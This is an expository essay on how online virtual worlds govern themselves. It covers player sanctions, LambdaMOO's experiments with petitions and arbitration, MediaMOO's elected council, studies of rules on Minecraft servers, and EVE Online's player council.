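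Sanctions could explain the difference. A player who faces bounties, attacks and a growing list of enemies may find the game expensive and unpleasant and quit. Boredom could also explain it, if attacking people stops being fun sooner than trading and talking with friends does. The causation may also run the other way. People who never meant to stay long have little reason to protect their reputation, so they may attack others freely and then leave as planned.

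The difference may partly result from the researchers measuring lifetimes in actions instead of days. Sending messages uses no points, while an attacker has to use points to travel to the victim. A talkative trader could therefore last 4,000 actions and an attacker 2,500, even if both played for the same number of days. The sample also excludes anyone who performed fewer than 1,000 actions, about 95 percent of the players in the log. If other players drove out some offenders within a week, the analysis omits those cases, which would be the most successful sanctions.

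Researchers could get closer to an answer by counting the days until players left, and comparing those who had attracted a bounty with equally hostile players who had not.

### The argument that norms cannot hold

Some legal scholars doubted that such sanctions could be very effective. Stoup (2008), in *The Development and Failure of Social Norms in Second Life*, accepts that useful norms had developed there but predicts that any such system will ultimately fail and that the operator and real-world governments will have to regulate. Long extends the argument to virtual worlds in general, starting from Ellickson's work on the ranchers of Shasta County. Ellickson's theory is that a close-knit group can maintain effective norms if its members have the power to punish one another, opportunities to use it, and information about who has done what.

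Long thinks that virtual worlds supply the information but do not adequately meet the other two conditions. Residents have little power because they can do only what the software allows. A rancher can drive a neighbour's stray cattle to an inconvenient place, but a Second Life householder cannot throw out a rude guest unless somebody has programmed a way to do so. Residents also have few opportunities to punish offenders, because an offender can return under another name and gossip about an avatar does not damage its user's reputation offline.

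In Second Life, one landowner put up giant billboards that spoiled his neighbours' view. The neighbours gossiped about him and kept sending him complaints, but he left the billboards up. Second Life also had an official punishment, the "Cornfield", which trapped an offender's avatar on a tractor and made it watch a film about a boy who turns to crime. Offenders escaped by creating a new avatar.

The argument is stronger if players can also leave the world easily, because offenders then don't need a new name. Long does not claim that leaving is easy, and thinks players lose a lot by leaving popular worlds such as World of Warcraft. An offender's departure can also mean that a norm was enforced successfully, as it would if the bullies of Pardus left because other players made their lives miserable. The greater danger is that victims leave before the offenders do.

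The studies above support Long's argument about determined offenders but contradict it about most other people. Twixt, like the owner of the billboards, ignored everything his neighbours could do to him. But most players observed the custom against droning, and it apparently became harder to defy as the campaign against him went on. Long himself lists several norms that had formed in virtual worlds, including the one about healers, so he can only conclude that such norms are too weak to govern, not that they never form. Shasta County's norms also lasted, even though one rancher there cared little about gossip.

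Changing identity is harder in some worlds than in others. Only characters who had reached level 40 could fight in Recluse's Victory, so a disgraced player who wanted a fresh start there first had to build up another character. This was less of a deterrent for experts. In the forum thread *Regarding Twixt*, one player recalls having raised most of a stable of 14 villains to the top level in that zone. Pardus makes changing identity harder, through restrictions of the kind Long recommends. Szell and Thurner (2009) explain in *Measuring social dynamics in a massive multiplayer online game* that its rules forbid multiple accounts and allow one character per universe. The Pardus results therefore cannot show that norms survive where identities are easy to replace. A proper test would compare similar worlds that differ in how hard it is to start over with a new identity.

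Players can also value a name for its own sake. Myers could have used a new name on each server, but he called his character Twixt every time, and his notoriety followed him. Players with friends, a guild rank or saved loot points would lose all of these if they took on a new identity.

Long's assumption that information is plentiful seems less likely to hold. Ellickson's theory requires people to know both the norms and who has broken them, but about a third of the players Huang and colleagues surveyed were unsure of the norms. A reputation score like eBay's, which Long proposes as a model, would show players that others disapproved of someone but not necessarily why.

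Long is right that residents depend on the software for the power to punish, but software can supply that power. Pardus has bounties, and building owners there can mark people as enemies, which shuts them out of the services in the owners' buildings. City of Heroes let supergroups expel their members. Players there could shun Twixt, gang up on him and frighten off his imitators, but only the company could remove him from the game, and it let him stay.

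## What happened when LambdaMOO tried to govern itself?

Unlike the company behind City of Heroes, the administrators of LambdaMOO tried to let residents decide whom to expel. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, opened this text world to the public in February 1991. According to *LambdaMOO*, a 2021 history from the series *50 Years of Text Games*, he first built a copy of his own house there. Residents then programmed new rooms, a working helicopter and a small town inside a model railway. They argued about government on mailing lists within the world, and many of those messages survive. Jennifer Mnookin used them in a 1996 article, which is the fullest account of the case. Ludlow (2001) reprinted it with a later epilogue in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*.

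### The wizards step back

Until late 1992 the wizards set the rules of conduct, settled quarrels and expelled the worst offenders. On 9 December Curtis, whose character Haakon was the chief wizard, announced a "New Direction". He wrote that more than 800 people a week were connecting from almost 30 countries, and that the wizards were failing to keep order among them. They were therefore "pulling out of the discipline/manners/arbitration business" and would from then on act as technicians, leaving residents to deal with one another's behaviour. Curtis acknowledged that he could still shut the world down at any moment, but told residents they had nothing to fear for the foreseeable future.

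One Monday night in March 1993, before anyone had worked out who would make decisions in the wizards' place, a user called Mr. Bungle attacked several others in the crowded living room. The journalist Julian Dibbell, whose article *A Rape in Cyberspace* made the case famous, retold it in the MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994). Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a programmed object that displayed the actions he typed as if other characters were performing them. With it he made his victims' characters appear to take part in violent sexual acts while their users watched. He continued from elsewhere after people threw him out of the room, and stopped only when a long-standing resident caged his character with a programmed gun.

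LambdaMOO's code let users defend themselves by "gagging" another user, which hid that person's text from their own screens. But everyone else in the living room would still have seen what Bungle was doing to the victim's character, and many women objected to having to manage the problem themselves.

Two days after the attack began, one victim called for Bungle to be "toaded", LambdaMOO's word for permanent expulsion. Only a wizard could do this, and residents disagreed about whether one should. Some pointed out that no rule prohibited what Bungle had done, and wanted laws and courts set up first. Others wanted the wizards to rule again. Technically minded libertarians considered jerks inevitable and thought people should rely on the gag command. The anarchists, who included the victim, disliked rules and police but badly wanted Bungle gone, so they described toading as a community turning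 its back on someone, not as an execution.

The residents met for hours without reaching a decision. Stivale (1997) reports in *help manners* that Bungle himself attended briefly. One wizard present concluded that there was a consensus and quietly expelled Bungle on his own authority.

Residents already had something close to a norm against such attacks, since most of them condemned Bungle and expected others to do the same. But they had no agreed way to turn that disapproval into a penalty that only wizards could impose through the software. The penalty was also weak, because Bungle soon got another internet account and returned as Dr. Jest, which Long would have predicted. People recognised his manner, but Dibbell was struck by how calmly they took his return. He thought the expulsion had been a symbolic punishment for a symbolic crime.

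### Petitions, ballots and arbitration

Curtis had been away on business throughout the affair. When he returned, he designed a system that let residents instruct the wizards. By early 1996, it worked as follows.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Petition | Any character at least 30 days old could write one, and needed ten signatures to submit it to the wizards |
| Vetting | A wizard checked it against five criteria |
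| Signatures | It then needed signatures equal to 5 percent of the average number of votes on past ballots, within a time limit |
| Ballot | Voting lasted two weeks, and the proposal needed at least twice as many votes for as against |

The wizards were supposed to check only whether a petition concerned a suitable subject, was precise enough to carry out, was technically feasible, and was unlikely to endanger the software or conflict with real-world law. They were not supposed to refuse a petition because they disliked it. If a wizard refused one, its author could revise it and try again.

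Major ballots attracted about 1,000 votes, including abstentions, so the 5 percent rule works out to about 50 signatures. The requirement seems to have been higher at first. At the 1994 forum, the MIT doctoral student Amy Bruckman put it at 177 signatures, in a community of 8,000 members. She observed that few petitions collected enough signatures but that almost all ballots passed. By February 1996, residents had approved 44 ballots, although only about 20 percent of the eligible people who logged in during the voting period voted on most of them.

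In an early ballot, residents set up a system for resolving disputes. Any resident who had suffered an injury, broadly understood, could open a case against another, including a wizard. The two sides agreed on an arbitrator from among volunteers who had been members for at least four months, or were assigned one at random. Anyone could comment on the case's public mailing list. The arbitrator could impose almost any penalty within LambdaMOO, from a smaller allowance of disk space to toading, but could not make new rules, bind third parties or order anything offline. The other arbitrators then voted on the decision and overturned it if at least five opposed it and opponents outnumbered supporters.

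This worked reasonably well for some cases. In one that Bruckman describes, a user sent an obscene message to every female character online. Within about three days, a mediator had heard both sides and decided to suspend the sender's programming privileges for three months. Mnookin describes a player who wanted to own object number 93939. LambdaMOO numbered new objects in sequence, so he created and destroyed hundreds of them to reach it. Others argued that the numbers were a common resource, and he temporarily lost some of his programming powers.

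Arbitrators also listened to the public comments. One had planned to publish information about the internet connection of a player who kept moving other people's characters to unpleasant places such as "Hell", but after discussion restricted the player's powers for two months instead. Another resident had designed this penalty for the case and named it "time out", after a day care centre's method of dealing with unruly children. The offender had already been punished several times under other names.

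Arbitrators' decisions set no precedents, so residents could repeat the same argument in every case. One successful ballot added a paragraph to "help manners", the world's guide to conduct, warning that sexual harassment might lead to permanent expulsion. Mnookin found that residents could not agree whether the paragraph was advice about courtesy or enforceable law, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

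### The 1994 ballot on virtual rape

In spring 1994, residents voted on a proposal to make toading the recommended penalty for virtual rape. Its author, who used the name Nancy, defined virtual rape as a violent or severely degrading sexual act against a character whose user had not explicitly consented.

Because everything in LambdaMOO was text, the proposal had to explain how an "act" differed from speech. Users could type one command to show their character saying something in quotation marks, and another to show the character doing something. The proposal treated the second kind of text as an act, along with text that a user falsely attributed to someone else's character. It treated quoted remarks, private messages and written notes as speech, and generally exempted them. Residents argued at length over whether this distinction made sense and whether punishments should depend on it.

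The vote was 541 in favour and 379 against, with 167 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, supporters had 59 percent of the vote, but they needed two-thirds. With 379 votes against, they would have needed 758 in favour.

The 379 people who voted against the proposal did not necessarily approve of virtual rape. Stivale, who voted against it, condemned the behaviour but thought the text did not distinguish adequately between abuse and play. People can share a norm but disagree on how to write it as a rule. Residents also voted 337 to 269 against a proposal from the opposite side, which would have made free speech a basic right and banned disputes over the content of speech alone.

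### SamIAm and Tchinek

One opponent of Nancy's proposal, a user called SamIAm, questioned her honesty during the debate. In mid-1994 he became the defendant in a dispute that residents still argued about years later.

In Stivale's account, a player called gru brought the case on behalf of people who remained anonymous, and the mediator decided the allegations were too sensitive to publish. According to rumours on the mailing list, SamIAm had abused one or more participants and threatened their jobs or safety offline. One accuser, whom SamIAm later identified as Nancy, also complained to the administrator of the computer system he used at work. To protect a project that depended on internet access, SamIAm's user agreed to stop all such activity. LambdaMOO then suspended his character for six months in his absence.

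Stivale discloses that he was close to SamIAm's user and had taken his side on the ballot. He says that he never saw the charges. He objects to the procedure and does not claim that SamIAm was innocent. A LambdaMOO wizard disputed his account of the procedure, telling a student interviewer that gru had acted alone and that nothing secret had taken place. Stivale replies that the mediator in this case, unlike those in earlier ones, left no record of specific charges.

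Mnookin tells the story differently. Her text does not name the parties, but her notes identify the case. She describes a man accused of threatening to use what he had learned about people in LambdaMOO to harass them offline, and writes that he left voluntarily. She quotes the arbitrator as saying that he could not punish events outside the virtual world, but that ignoring them would encourage people to take their quarrels offline. If the accusation was true, the accusers had a good reason to want anonymity. But the secrecy kept other residents from judging whether it was true, even though a public mailing list was the main check on arbitrators.

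In January 1995, around the time the suspension ended, a new character called Tchinek appeared and claimed to represent a group of users. Stivale accepts this claim in his text, but in his chronology he lists the episode as SamIAm's return under a new name. Tchinek published the letter that the accuser had sent to SamIAm's workplace, at first including the accuser's name and address. The accuser opened disputes against both Tchinek and SamIAm.

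Tchinek then opened disputes against every arbitrator in LambdaMOO and quickly withdrew them. As a sensible protection against bias, the software barred arbitrators from judging anyone they had previously been in a dispute with. But it could not distinguish real disputes from the ones Tchinek had invented a few minutes earlier, so every arbitrator was now ineligible to judge Tchinek.

The wizards rewrote the code to close the loophole. The arbitrators who then took the two cases concluded independently that the community should fix the system and not punish Tchinek. One of them wrote that arbitration was "becoming the haven for the lynch mob" and expected to take few further cases. In April 1995 residents passed a ballot declaring that the justice system applied to every character and that nobody could use a second character to escape a penalty.

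According to Stivale, Tchinek's campaign showed that determined people could manipulate the process. It did, but publishing somebody's name and address was an odd way to protest against offline retaliation.

### More law or less?

By 1995 most politically active residents agreed that arbitration was not working. Mnookin divides them into "formalizers", who wanted clearer laws and stronger institutions, and "resisters", who wanted less law or none.

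The formalizers' main proposal was an elected Judicial Review Board, also known as the LambdaMOO Supreme Court. It would have decided what the rules meant and heard complaints about how wizards had vetted or implemented petitions. More people voted for it than against it, but it fell short of the required two-thirds. A bill of rights also fell short. Another bill of rights, which covered privacy, property, harassment, free expression and due process, never reached a vote. Its supporters worked on it for more than a year, but the wizards considered too many of its details unclear.

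Many resisters thought their neighbours had forgotten they were playing a game. One of their ballots, which lost by 345 to 376, would have let people leave the arbitration system and hit one another with virtual plastic bats instead. Anyone who received enough hits would have been banished for 24 hours. Another ballot, which lost by 304 to 404, would have added a boring suit and an ugly tie to the description of anybody whose political petition passed vetting. The wizards rejected a petition to settle disputes by playing Scrabble, because friends could have staged disputes to win each other extra disk space.

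Some resisters had a more serious objection. One opposed the court because it would make broken procedures permanent when residents needed more freedom to experiment.

Mnookin argues that the formalizers wanted law for symbolic as well as practical reasons. Many games have rules, but an institution like a supreme court would show that LambdaMOO was a society. If she is right, the two sides could not easily have compromised on the details, because they disagreed about what LambdaMOO was. The formalizers won majorities but not the two-thirds they needed, and none of the resisters' measures won even a simple majority. The two-thirds threshold therefore kept in place an arbitration system that almost everyone criticised.

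Both sides borrowed heavily from American political ideas. Most participants assumed they had rights to free speech and privacy, though no LambdaMOO rule guaranteed either. The resisters often defended free speech most fiercely. Although residents could have programmed almost any political system, they kept proposing courts and bills of rights.

### The wizards take power back

On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that LambdaMOO would take "Another Direction", in a statement that Stivale reprints in full. They wrote that they had tried for three and a half years to make only technical decisions, but that the line between technical and social decisions was "not a clear one, and never can be". They said they had made social decisions unintentionally and would now make them openly. Petitions and arbitration would continue, but the wizards could veto any part of a successful ballot and any arbitrator's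 decision, and could refuse to vet petitions for reasons beyond the original five.

LambdaMOO's history supports their claim about technical decisions. When the wizards closed Tchinek's loophole, they changed a few lines of code and also decided who could judge whom. When they found a bill of rights too vague to implement, they kept it from the voters. The voting program also reflected political choices. It made people scroll through a petition before signing it, and it hid the running totals during a ballot, which discouraged tactical voting. Mnookin points out that anyone who turns a petition into code also has to interpret it.

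If technicians inevitably make social decisions, that is also a reason to let somebody review those decisions, as the Judicial Review Board would have done, so it does not show that the wizards should have had the final word. The wizards had a stronger argument about responsibility. LambdaMOO ran on one machine at one site, under real laws, and somebody had to answer for what happened on it. The wizards therefore refused to give wizard powers to anyone whom residents elected but Curtis did not trust. A more personal reason they gave was that residents harassed them whenever they failed to keep technical and social matters apart, and they were no longer willing to put up with it.

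The day after the announcement, a resident proposed a ballot to endorse it. The ballot passed by 321 to 111. Another 272 people, or 39 percent of participants, abstained, compared with 15 percent in the vote on virtual rape. One opponent said that consenting to the wizards' decision was like consenting to the sunrise. The result probably reflects resignation as well as support.

The wizards also let residents petition at any time to shut LambdaMOO down. If a petition collected enough signatures to become a ballot, and at least as many people voted for closure as against it, the wizards would switch the world off after eight weeks.

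A petition to shut down LambdaMOO became a ballot on 10 March 1997. Some residents were upset that unhappy members could try to destroy the whole place when they were free to leave. One person who had signed the petition voted against closure and hoped the threat would make people appreciate what they had. When voting closed on 24 March, 95 people had voted to shut LambdaMOO down and 1,406 to keep it, with 68 abstentions. Turnout was the highest in LambdaMOO's history.

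The wizards had offered a choice between LambdaMOO under their rule and no LambdaMOO. The result shows that residents valued the place, but it does not show that they preferred wizard rule to a working democracy. It also did not include the people who had already left in disgust.

### MediaMOO's elected council

Bruckman had watched LambdaMOO's direct democracy with interest, but she tried a different system in MediaMOO, a text world for media researchers that she had opened at MIT in January 1993. Its members, about 1,000 in all, applied for admission and used their real names. Some were angry that she had rejected their friends and wanted to know who decided on admissions. She also thought LambdaMOO's system gave too much power to people with enough spare time to read hundreds of messages.

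MediaMOO therefore set up an elected council in November 1993, as some game companies did later. Anyone with the support of fifteen members could join the council. Members could withdraw their support at any time, and the software updated the count every hour, so a councillor could lose office almost immediately.

At the forum in May 1994, Bruckman still hoped that users, rather than the software's owners, would come to control such worlds. The council dissolved a few months later. By her 1996 talk at MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality*, she considered the experiment a failure and promised never to speak about it again.

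Bruckman had let the councillors work out their own powers and procedures. One of them insisted on deciding by consensus, and the others could not adopt another method without a consensus. One of the first problems they faced was a sexual harassment complaint from a woman on the council. They also spent a lot of time on admissions. Bruckman thought that a selective policy made MediaMOO special, but many members objected to exclusivity on principle.

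SamIAm's case then spread from LambdaMOO to MediaMOO, where some of his accusers were councillors, and the council decided to exclude him there too. According to Stivale, Bruckman accepted this at first, then opened a public discussion and reversed the decision once people suspected a conflict of interest. Her intervention may well have been fairer than the council's decision, but it also showed that the council could not overrule her.

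In a letter that Bruckman read out in her 1996 talk, the councillor Michael Day wrote that he had a full-time job and could not keep up with the objections. He had expected one brief answer to each to be enough, but the objectors kept writing. He felt that people with more time had shouted the council down, even though many members agreed with the council. Looking back two years later, he suspected that MediaMOO had never needed a council.

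### Competing explanations

One reading is that democracy itself failed. Bruckman described LambdaMOO's political discussions as a "horrendous flame-fest" that sensible people avoided. She read out a random message from the last thousand on its social issues list, in which the writer defended calling another resident a fascist. Mnookin draws a lesson about the legal philosopher Roberto Unger's argument that people should make their institutions easier to challenge and change. LambdaMOO's residents knew that they could rewrite everything, and the result was exhausting conflict and then stalemate. Many ended up wanting institutions that were harder to change.

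The residents passed 44 ballots and settled some disputes. A majority of voters also supported a court that might have fixed some of the system's worst faults. This record is clearer evidence against particular arrangements, such as the two-thirds threshold and the lack of precedents, than against self-government in general.

Stivale emphasizes that the wizards never gave up real power. On this view, the 1996 announcement only made this official. Curtis had created the petition system by decree, and the wizards vetted petitions, wrote the code and could remove anyone. Bruckman likewise admitted that she never fully gave up control of MediaMOO, and said that a community could not really be democratic unless its members owned the machine. She called this incidental, but it seems more important. Even her mildest comment carried special weight with the council because everybody knew that she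 could overrule it. Still, the host's power does not explain why residents fought so bitterly with one another.

A third explanation is that a small number of people wore out the volunteers. Day's letter and the wizards' complaints of harassment both support this, although they come from the people who felt worn out. The critics saw themselves differently. A resident called Sunny spent 1994 accusing officeholders of protecting one another's interests. Opponents brought several disputes against her and held a ballot on whether to expel her permanently. Officials found her persistence a nuisance, but residents who distrusted them valued it. When the system was about to delete her character for inactivity at the end of 1995, other residents proposed a ballot to preserve it for ever.

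These explanations are compatible. The wizards kept final responsibility, so every serious grievance eventually reached them. A few people could keep a grievance alive indefinitely because anyone could post without limit, and the supermajority rule prevented residents from agreeing on a remedy. MediaMOO had representatives instead of direct voting and ran into similar trouble, which suggests that direct voting was not the main cause. However, the comparison is weak evidence because many people belonged to both worlds and carried at least one quarrel from one to the other.

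After the wizards took power back, the number of disputes fell, and residents noticed that they could now ask a sympathetic wizard to intervene. By the following spring, nobody had created a major new institution. According to *LambdaMOO*, many core members had drifted away during the political years because the arguments had taken the fun out of the place, and from the late 1990s graphical online games attracted far more people.

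LambdaMOO still exists, run by volunteers. In 2021 a visitor would typically find about a dozen active users, scattered around a mansion full of sleeping characters whose owners had not logged in for years. The most recent official news bulletin was from 2004. An advertisement for a long-defunct dial-up service hung on a noticeboard in the library, beside a message from a lonely Italian quarantined with COVID-19.

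## Who makes the rules in worlds run by owners and companies?

Unlike LambdaMOO's wizards, most hosts never try to give power away. On a typical Minecraft server, the person who pays for the machine makes all the rules, and researchers have compared thousands of these small owners. In a commercial game, the company makes the rules. The maker of the space game EVE Online is unusual among companies in having let its players elect a council since 2008.

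### Five thousand Minecraft servers

In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2019) used a program that contacted 370,000 Minecraft servers several times a day from November 2014 to November 2016. It recorded which players were online, how many players each server could hold, and what software the administrator had installed. They excluded large professional servers and those that had disconnected, had lasted less than a month, or did not fully report their software, which left 5,216 servers.

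They measured a server's success by its "core group", the number of players who came back at least once a week for at least four consecutive weeks. They compared this with the maximum number of simultaneous players set by the server's administrator, because a core group of four is a good result on a server built for four players but a poor one on a server built for a hundred.

Most servers failed by this standard. The median server lasted eight weeks and had a core group of one. Only 35 percent of administrators ever recruited a core group larger than themselves, and fewer than 5 percent built one of more than four.

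A new Minecraft server has almost no rules. Administrators add them by installing plugins, which Frey and Sumner call rules even though they are small programs. Lockette gives players private storage that others cannot steal from. WorldBorder limits the size of the world, which saves disk space. LogBlock keeps a history of every object, so an administrator can find out who wrecked a house.

They measured the complexity of a server's governance in three main ways. *Rule count* is the number of governance plugins. *Rule diversity* is how many of four kinds of plugin the server has: those for communication, for spreading information, for exchange, and for strengthening the administrator's control. *Rule scope* is how many of three problems the plugins address: bad behaviour, shortages of physical resources such as memory and bandwidth, and the management of virtual resources such as in-game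 money. If a server's only governance plugins are three that help the administrator catch vandals, its rule count is three, but its diversity and scope are both one.

Larger servers had more plugins, including more that strengthen the administrator, and their plugins covered more problems. The relationship was modest. Each extra governance plugin was associated with a player limit about 6 percent higher, and adding the rule count to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 19 to 24 percent. Among larger servers, those with more plugins covering more problems also tended to have bigger core groups.

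On small servers, the governance measures made no clear difference. Frey makes the same point in a post on the blog Enfascination, *Bringing big data to the science of community*, where he writes that someone who wants a community of four can be a despot or a socialist, or decide by consensus or by rolling dice.

The study tested a theory from Ostrom's school that communities need a variety of institutions to deal with complicated problems. The results support only part of it. When the researchers put all their measures into one model, having more rules was still associated with success on larger servers, but the effect of scope disappeared and greater diversity was associated with smaller core groups. They attribute this to overlap between the measures, which is plausible, but diversity was the measure closest to the theory.

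### Why do administrators dominate?

Frey and Sumner argue that players prefer strong administrators. A player can easily leave a Minecraft server and keep the same identity, and therefore many of the same friends, on the next one. If players still gather where administrators have more power, they presumably prefer it. Frey and Sumner cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that tyrants who have to compete for subjects may govern as if they were benevolent.

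Their own figures give this argument little support. Plugins that strengthen the administrator were more common on larger servers, measured by the player limit the administrator chose. But they had no significant relationship with the size of the core group, either alone or in combination with server size. The firm finding is only that people who plan for more players give themselves more control, not that this control attracts players. Frey's blog post goes further than the statistics in stating that large communities do better the more they empower the administrator.

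Frey and Sumner also proposed a test of why governance grows. If it grows because the people in charge entrench themselves, or because old rules pile up by accident, it should increase with community size without making communities more successful, but if it grows in response to real problems, it should predict success. Plugins for managing memory and bandwidth fit the problem-solving explanation, since larger servers that used more of them had bigger core groups. The administrator plugins fit entrenchment or accident better. Failing to find an effect on success does not prove that there is none, but it is a poor basis for concluding that players benefit from strong rulers.

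The most obvious objection is that Minecraft's software starts every server as what Frey calls a "tyrano-anarchy", with one ruler and no rules. There were therefore no default democracies to compare with the autocracies. Players' choices among thousands of servers run by autocrats show which autocrat they prefer, but not whether they would rather vote.

Even the sounder result, about the number of plugins, does not establish causation. An administrator whose server fills up will meet more vandals and have more reason to install plugins, so success may come before the plugins. Frey and Sumner acknowledge this, and also that a charismatic leader might produce both a loyal following and careful governance. They defend a causal reading by arguing that no server can keep a large core group without solving its resource problems. This argument is reasonable for memory and bandwidth, but someone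 could solve those problems after a vote as well as by decree.

Excluding short-lived servers also distorts the comparison. The researchers left out about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, so any server whose overbearing administrator drove everyone away in the first week is missing from the data. Of the roughly 80,000 that lasted longer, only about one in fifteen reported enough about its software to stay in the sample. Administrators who publish that information may well govern differently from those who don't.

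A more mundane explanation for why administrators dominate amateur servers is that they supply all the money and time. Few people would do that for strangers who could then vote them out.

The makers of Modpol, a toolkit for self-government in game worlds, think the software's defaults matter more. University of Colorado Boulder's announcement, *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance*, describes friends who decide everything together at a picnic, then continue online, where one of them has absolute power over the rest because she happened to set up the group. It calls this "implicit feudalism" and traces it to early bulletin boards, which copied the permission systems of computer software. It also mentions Frey's finding that autocracy is the norm on Minecraft servers and raises the question of whether that would still be true if players had different tools.

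Modpol runs in Minetest, an open-source game that resembles Minecraft. Modpol gives powers to groups rather than individuals, and by default a group acts only if all its members consent. Members can replace this with another procedure, such as a voting scheme or a jury. They can also create an autocracy, but only by choosing to delegate decisions to a group with one member. A new group forms inside an existing one and inherits its rules, so people start with rules they already know.

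Unanimous consent works well for small decisions, such as where to have a picnic, because anyone can object and the others will usually change the plan. It is a riskier default for a group with a serious dispute. As on MediaMOO's council, one member could stop the group from switching to majority voting. Modpol also doesn't change who controls the machine it runs on, and whoever does can remove the toolkit.

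The announcement presents a prototype and gives no results from players, but Modpol makes a much better test possible. Researchers could randomly assign new servers either the usual single ruler or a Modpol group, then see which kept their players and how many groups changed their form of government. If most of the Modpol groups quickly handed power to one person, Frey and Sumner's claim about preferences would look much stronger.

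### What administrators put in writing

Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, extended the comparison to written rules. They compared 9,855 Minecraft servers and 45 private World of Warcraft servers (which players run without the company's permission) with about 67,000 discussion communities on Reddit. They asked whether mature communities need more formal rules, because they have more people and problems to manage, or fewer, because their members already know how to behave.

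More mature communities generally had more rules. The researchers measured maturity by age, size or users' commitment, depending on the data available for each platform. For World of Warcraft servers, they knew only age, and each additional year was associated with about 9 percent more written rules. On Minecraft, size and commitment were associated with more rules, but age alone was not. The Minecraft figures also count governance plugins, because written rules there mostly appear on in-game signs, which hold about 60 characters each.

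The private World of Warcraft servers were much more bureaucratic. The median server had 81 written rules and had lasted more than seven years, and one server had 732 rules. These servers hold far more players than a typical Minecraft server. Some have appeal systems, ranks of moderators, and rules that constrain moderators as well as players. Old servers may have many rules because rules help a server survive, or because they have had longer to write them. Frey and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right.

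They also trained a program to sort the statements in these rules into three types. Some describe what people can do, such as where they can find the full rules. Others say what people should or must do but state no penalty, such as one World of Warcraft server's instruction never to share account information. The third type adds a penalty, such as a Minecraft server's warning that anyone using hacked software will be banned. The second type made up 83.5 percent of the total and was the most common on all three platforms. The researchers call these statements "norms", but they are written rules, and the data don't show whether players followed them or expected others to.

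The great majority of the statements came from Reddit, so the overall percentage mainly describes Reddit. Threats of penalties seemed more common on the World of Warcraft servers. The program's sorting was also imperfect, since even the human coders who labelled examples for it agreed only moderately on each statement's type.

Frey and colleagues infer that communities are generally reluctant to back their rules with punishment, but the wording of the rules does not establish this. An administrator can ban anyone at any time, whether or not a rule mentions a ban, and everybody on the server knows it. A rule with no stated penalty may be gentle advice, or it may leave the administrator free to decide each case. If a rule sets a three-day ban for theft, the thief at least knows that the ban will end.

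### EVE Online's elected council

A player who dislikes one Minecraft server can find another, but all EVE Online players share a single copy of the world, and anyone who leaves gives up their ships, their money and a reputation that may have taken years to build. Competition between hosts therefore does less to restrain EVE's company, CCP of Reykjavik, which renamed itself Fenris Creations in 2026. Players can still threaten to quit the game, as players of other games have done after unpopular redesigns.

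Ireland's (2013) anthropology thesis, *"Democracy" in a Virtual World*, traces the council to a scandal. Players in EVE form corporations, the game's version of guilds, and corporations form alliances that fight wars over territory. In 2007 a player spying on one corporation's private forum published evidence that a CCP employee known as T20 had given the corporation valuable ship blueprints. The corporation belonged to Band of Brothers, one of the game's most powerful alliances. Players alleged that CCP had known for eight months. CCP banned the spy and deleted discussions of the affair, which made players angrier.

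CCP's chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, compared EVE to "an emerging nation" accused of corruption. He said the people of such a nation would not believe their government's denials and needed institutions that could check on it. CCP assigned an employee, Pétur Óskarsson, to design one. He studied LambdaMOO and concluded that its residents had lacked a way to agree on their demands before taking them to the people in charge. Under his plan, players would debate proposals on the official forum until they reached a rough consensus, and representatives would vote on which to pass to the developers. Players elected the first nine representatives, known as the Council of Stellar Management, in May 2008.

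The council could not order CCP to do anything. Early members complained that their votes changed nothing, and one begged the company, "Please use us!" The council elected in 2011 dropped weekly meetings and formal votes for a permanent online chat with the developers. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reports that its role had shifted from collecting players' complaints to advising on the company's ideas and priorities. A year later, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's seventh CSM results are in* (2012), the company consulted it on practically everything.

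Access made the council more useful to CCP but harder for players to judge. Members signed confidentiality agreements, so they could not tell voters about unannounced features. If they claimed credit afterwards, they looked like politicians presenting the developers' work as their own. Óskarsson had imagined a public debate that produced a common position, but the council came to resemble a lobbying group. One of Ireland's interviewees called it "not an effective democracy at all" and warned her against believing the company's marketing about a parliament in space.

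The council showed the most influence in 2011, when an expansion called Incarna set off protests that players remember as the "Summer of Rage". According to Ireland, council members used their press contacts and the threat of bad publicity to push their demands. CCP, one of the few Icelandic companies to survive the country's economic collapse, was losing money over the affair. Its next expansion addressed the council's concerns. Many players came to regard this council as the most effective they had elected, although some disapproved of its methods.

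Ireland attributes the council's success to EVE's culture, in which players admire leaders who use every available weapon and regard democracy as a weakness in wartime. That may explain the council's tactics, but the result could be due to the money. CCP's customers were angry too, and the company might have changed course without the council's intervention. Either way, the council's influence did not come from any power in its founding document.

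### Who votes, and what they get

Turnout has risen and fallen without a clear trend. The figures for 2011, 2012 and 2021 come from The Nosy Gamer (2021), a player's blog. The later figures come from *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (wilhelm2451, 2026), on another player's blog, which repeats the company's totals.

| Election | Votes |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 49,096 |
| 2012 | 59,109 |
| 2021 | 38,086 |
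| 2022 | 30,814 |
| 2023 | 47,155 |
| 2024 | 35,701 |
| 2025 | 49,870 |
| 2026 | 32,675 |

Votes are cast by account, and one person may own several accounts. In 2025 CCP celebrated the second-highest turnout ever, but its *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) also mentions that every account that voted received an in-game reward. A year later the vote total was about a third lower, though still typical of the past decade.

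Large alliances have long tried to control these elections. In 2013 CCP adopted the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and any vote a candidate doesn't need passes to the voter's next choice. Disciplined blocs still do well under it, though roughly in proportion to their size. In November 2026 an alliance called Goonswarm Federation got 6,470 accounts to submit the same ranked list, about 20 percent of all votes. With ten seats to fill, the usual quota for winning a seat is just over one-eleventh of the votes, here about 2,970, so Goonswarm had enough for two seats and part of a third. Two of its members won in the first round of counting and a third in the twenty-second.

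After the count, the company chooses two more members from the candidates who finished eleventh to twentieth, which it says fills gaps in the council's expertise. Wilhelm2451, who belongs to Goonswarm, accepts that the appointments can bring in missing points of view but suspects that the company also uses them to pick people who agree with what it has already decided. In 2026, the two appointments reduced the share of seats held by representatives of the big territorial alliances from six of ten to six of twelve. Smaller groups of players may reasonably see that as an improvement, but the company decides whose views are missing.

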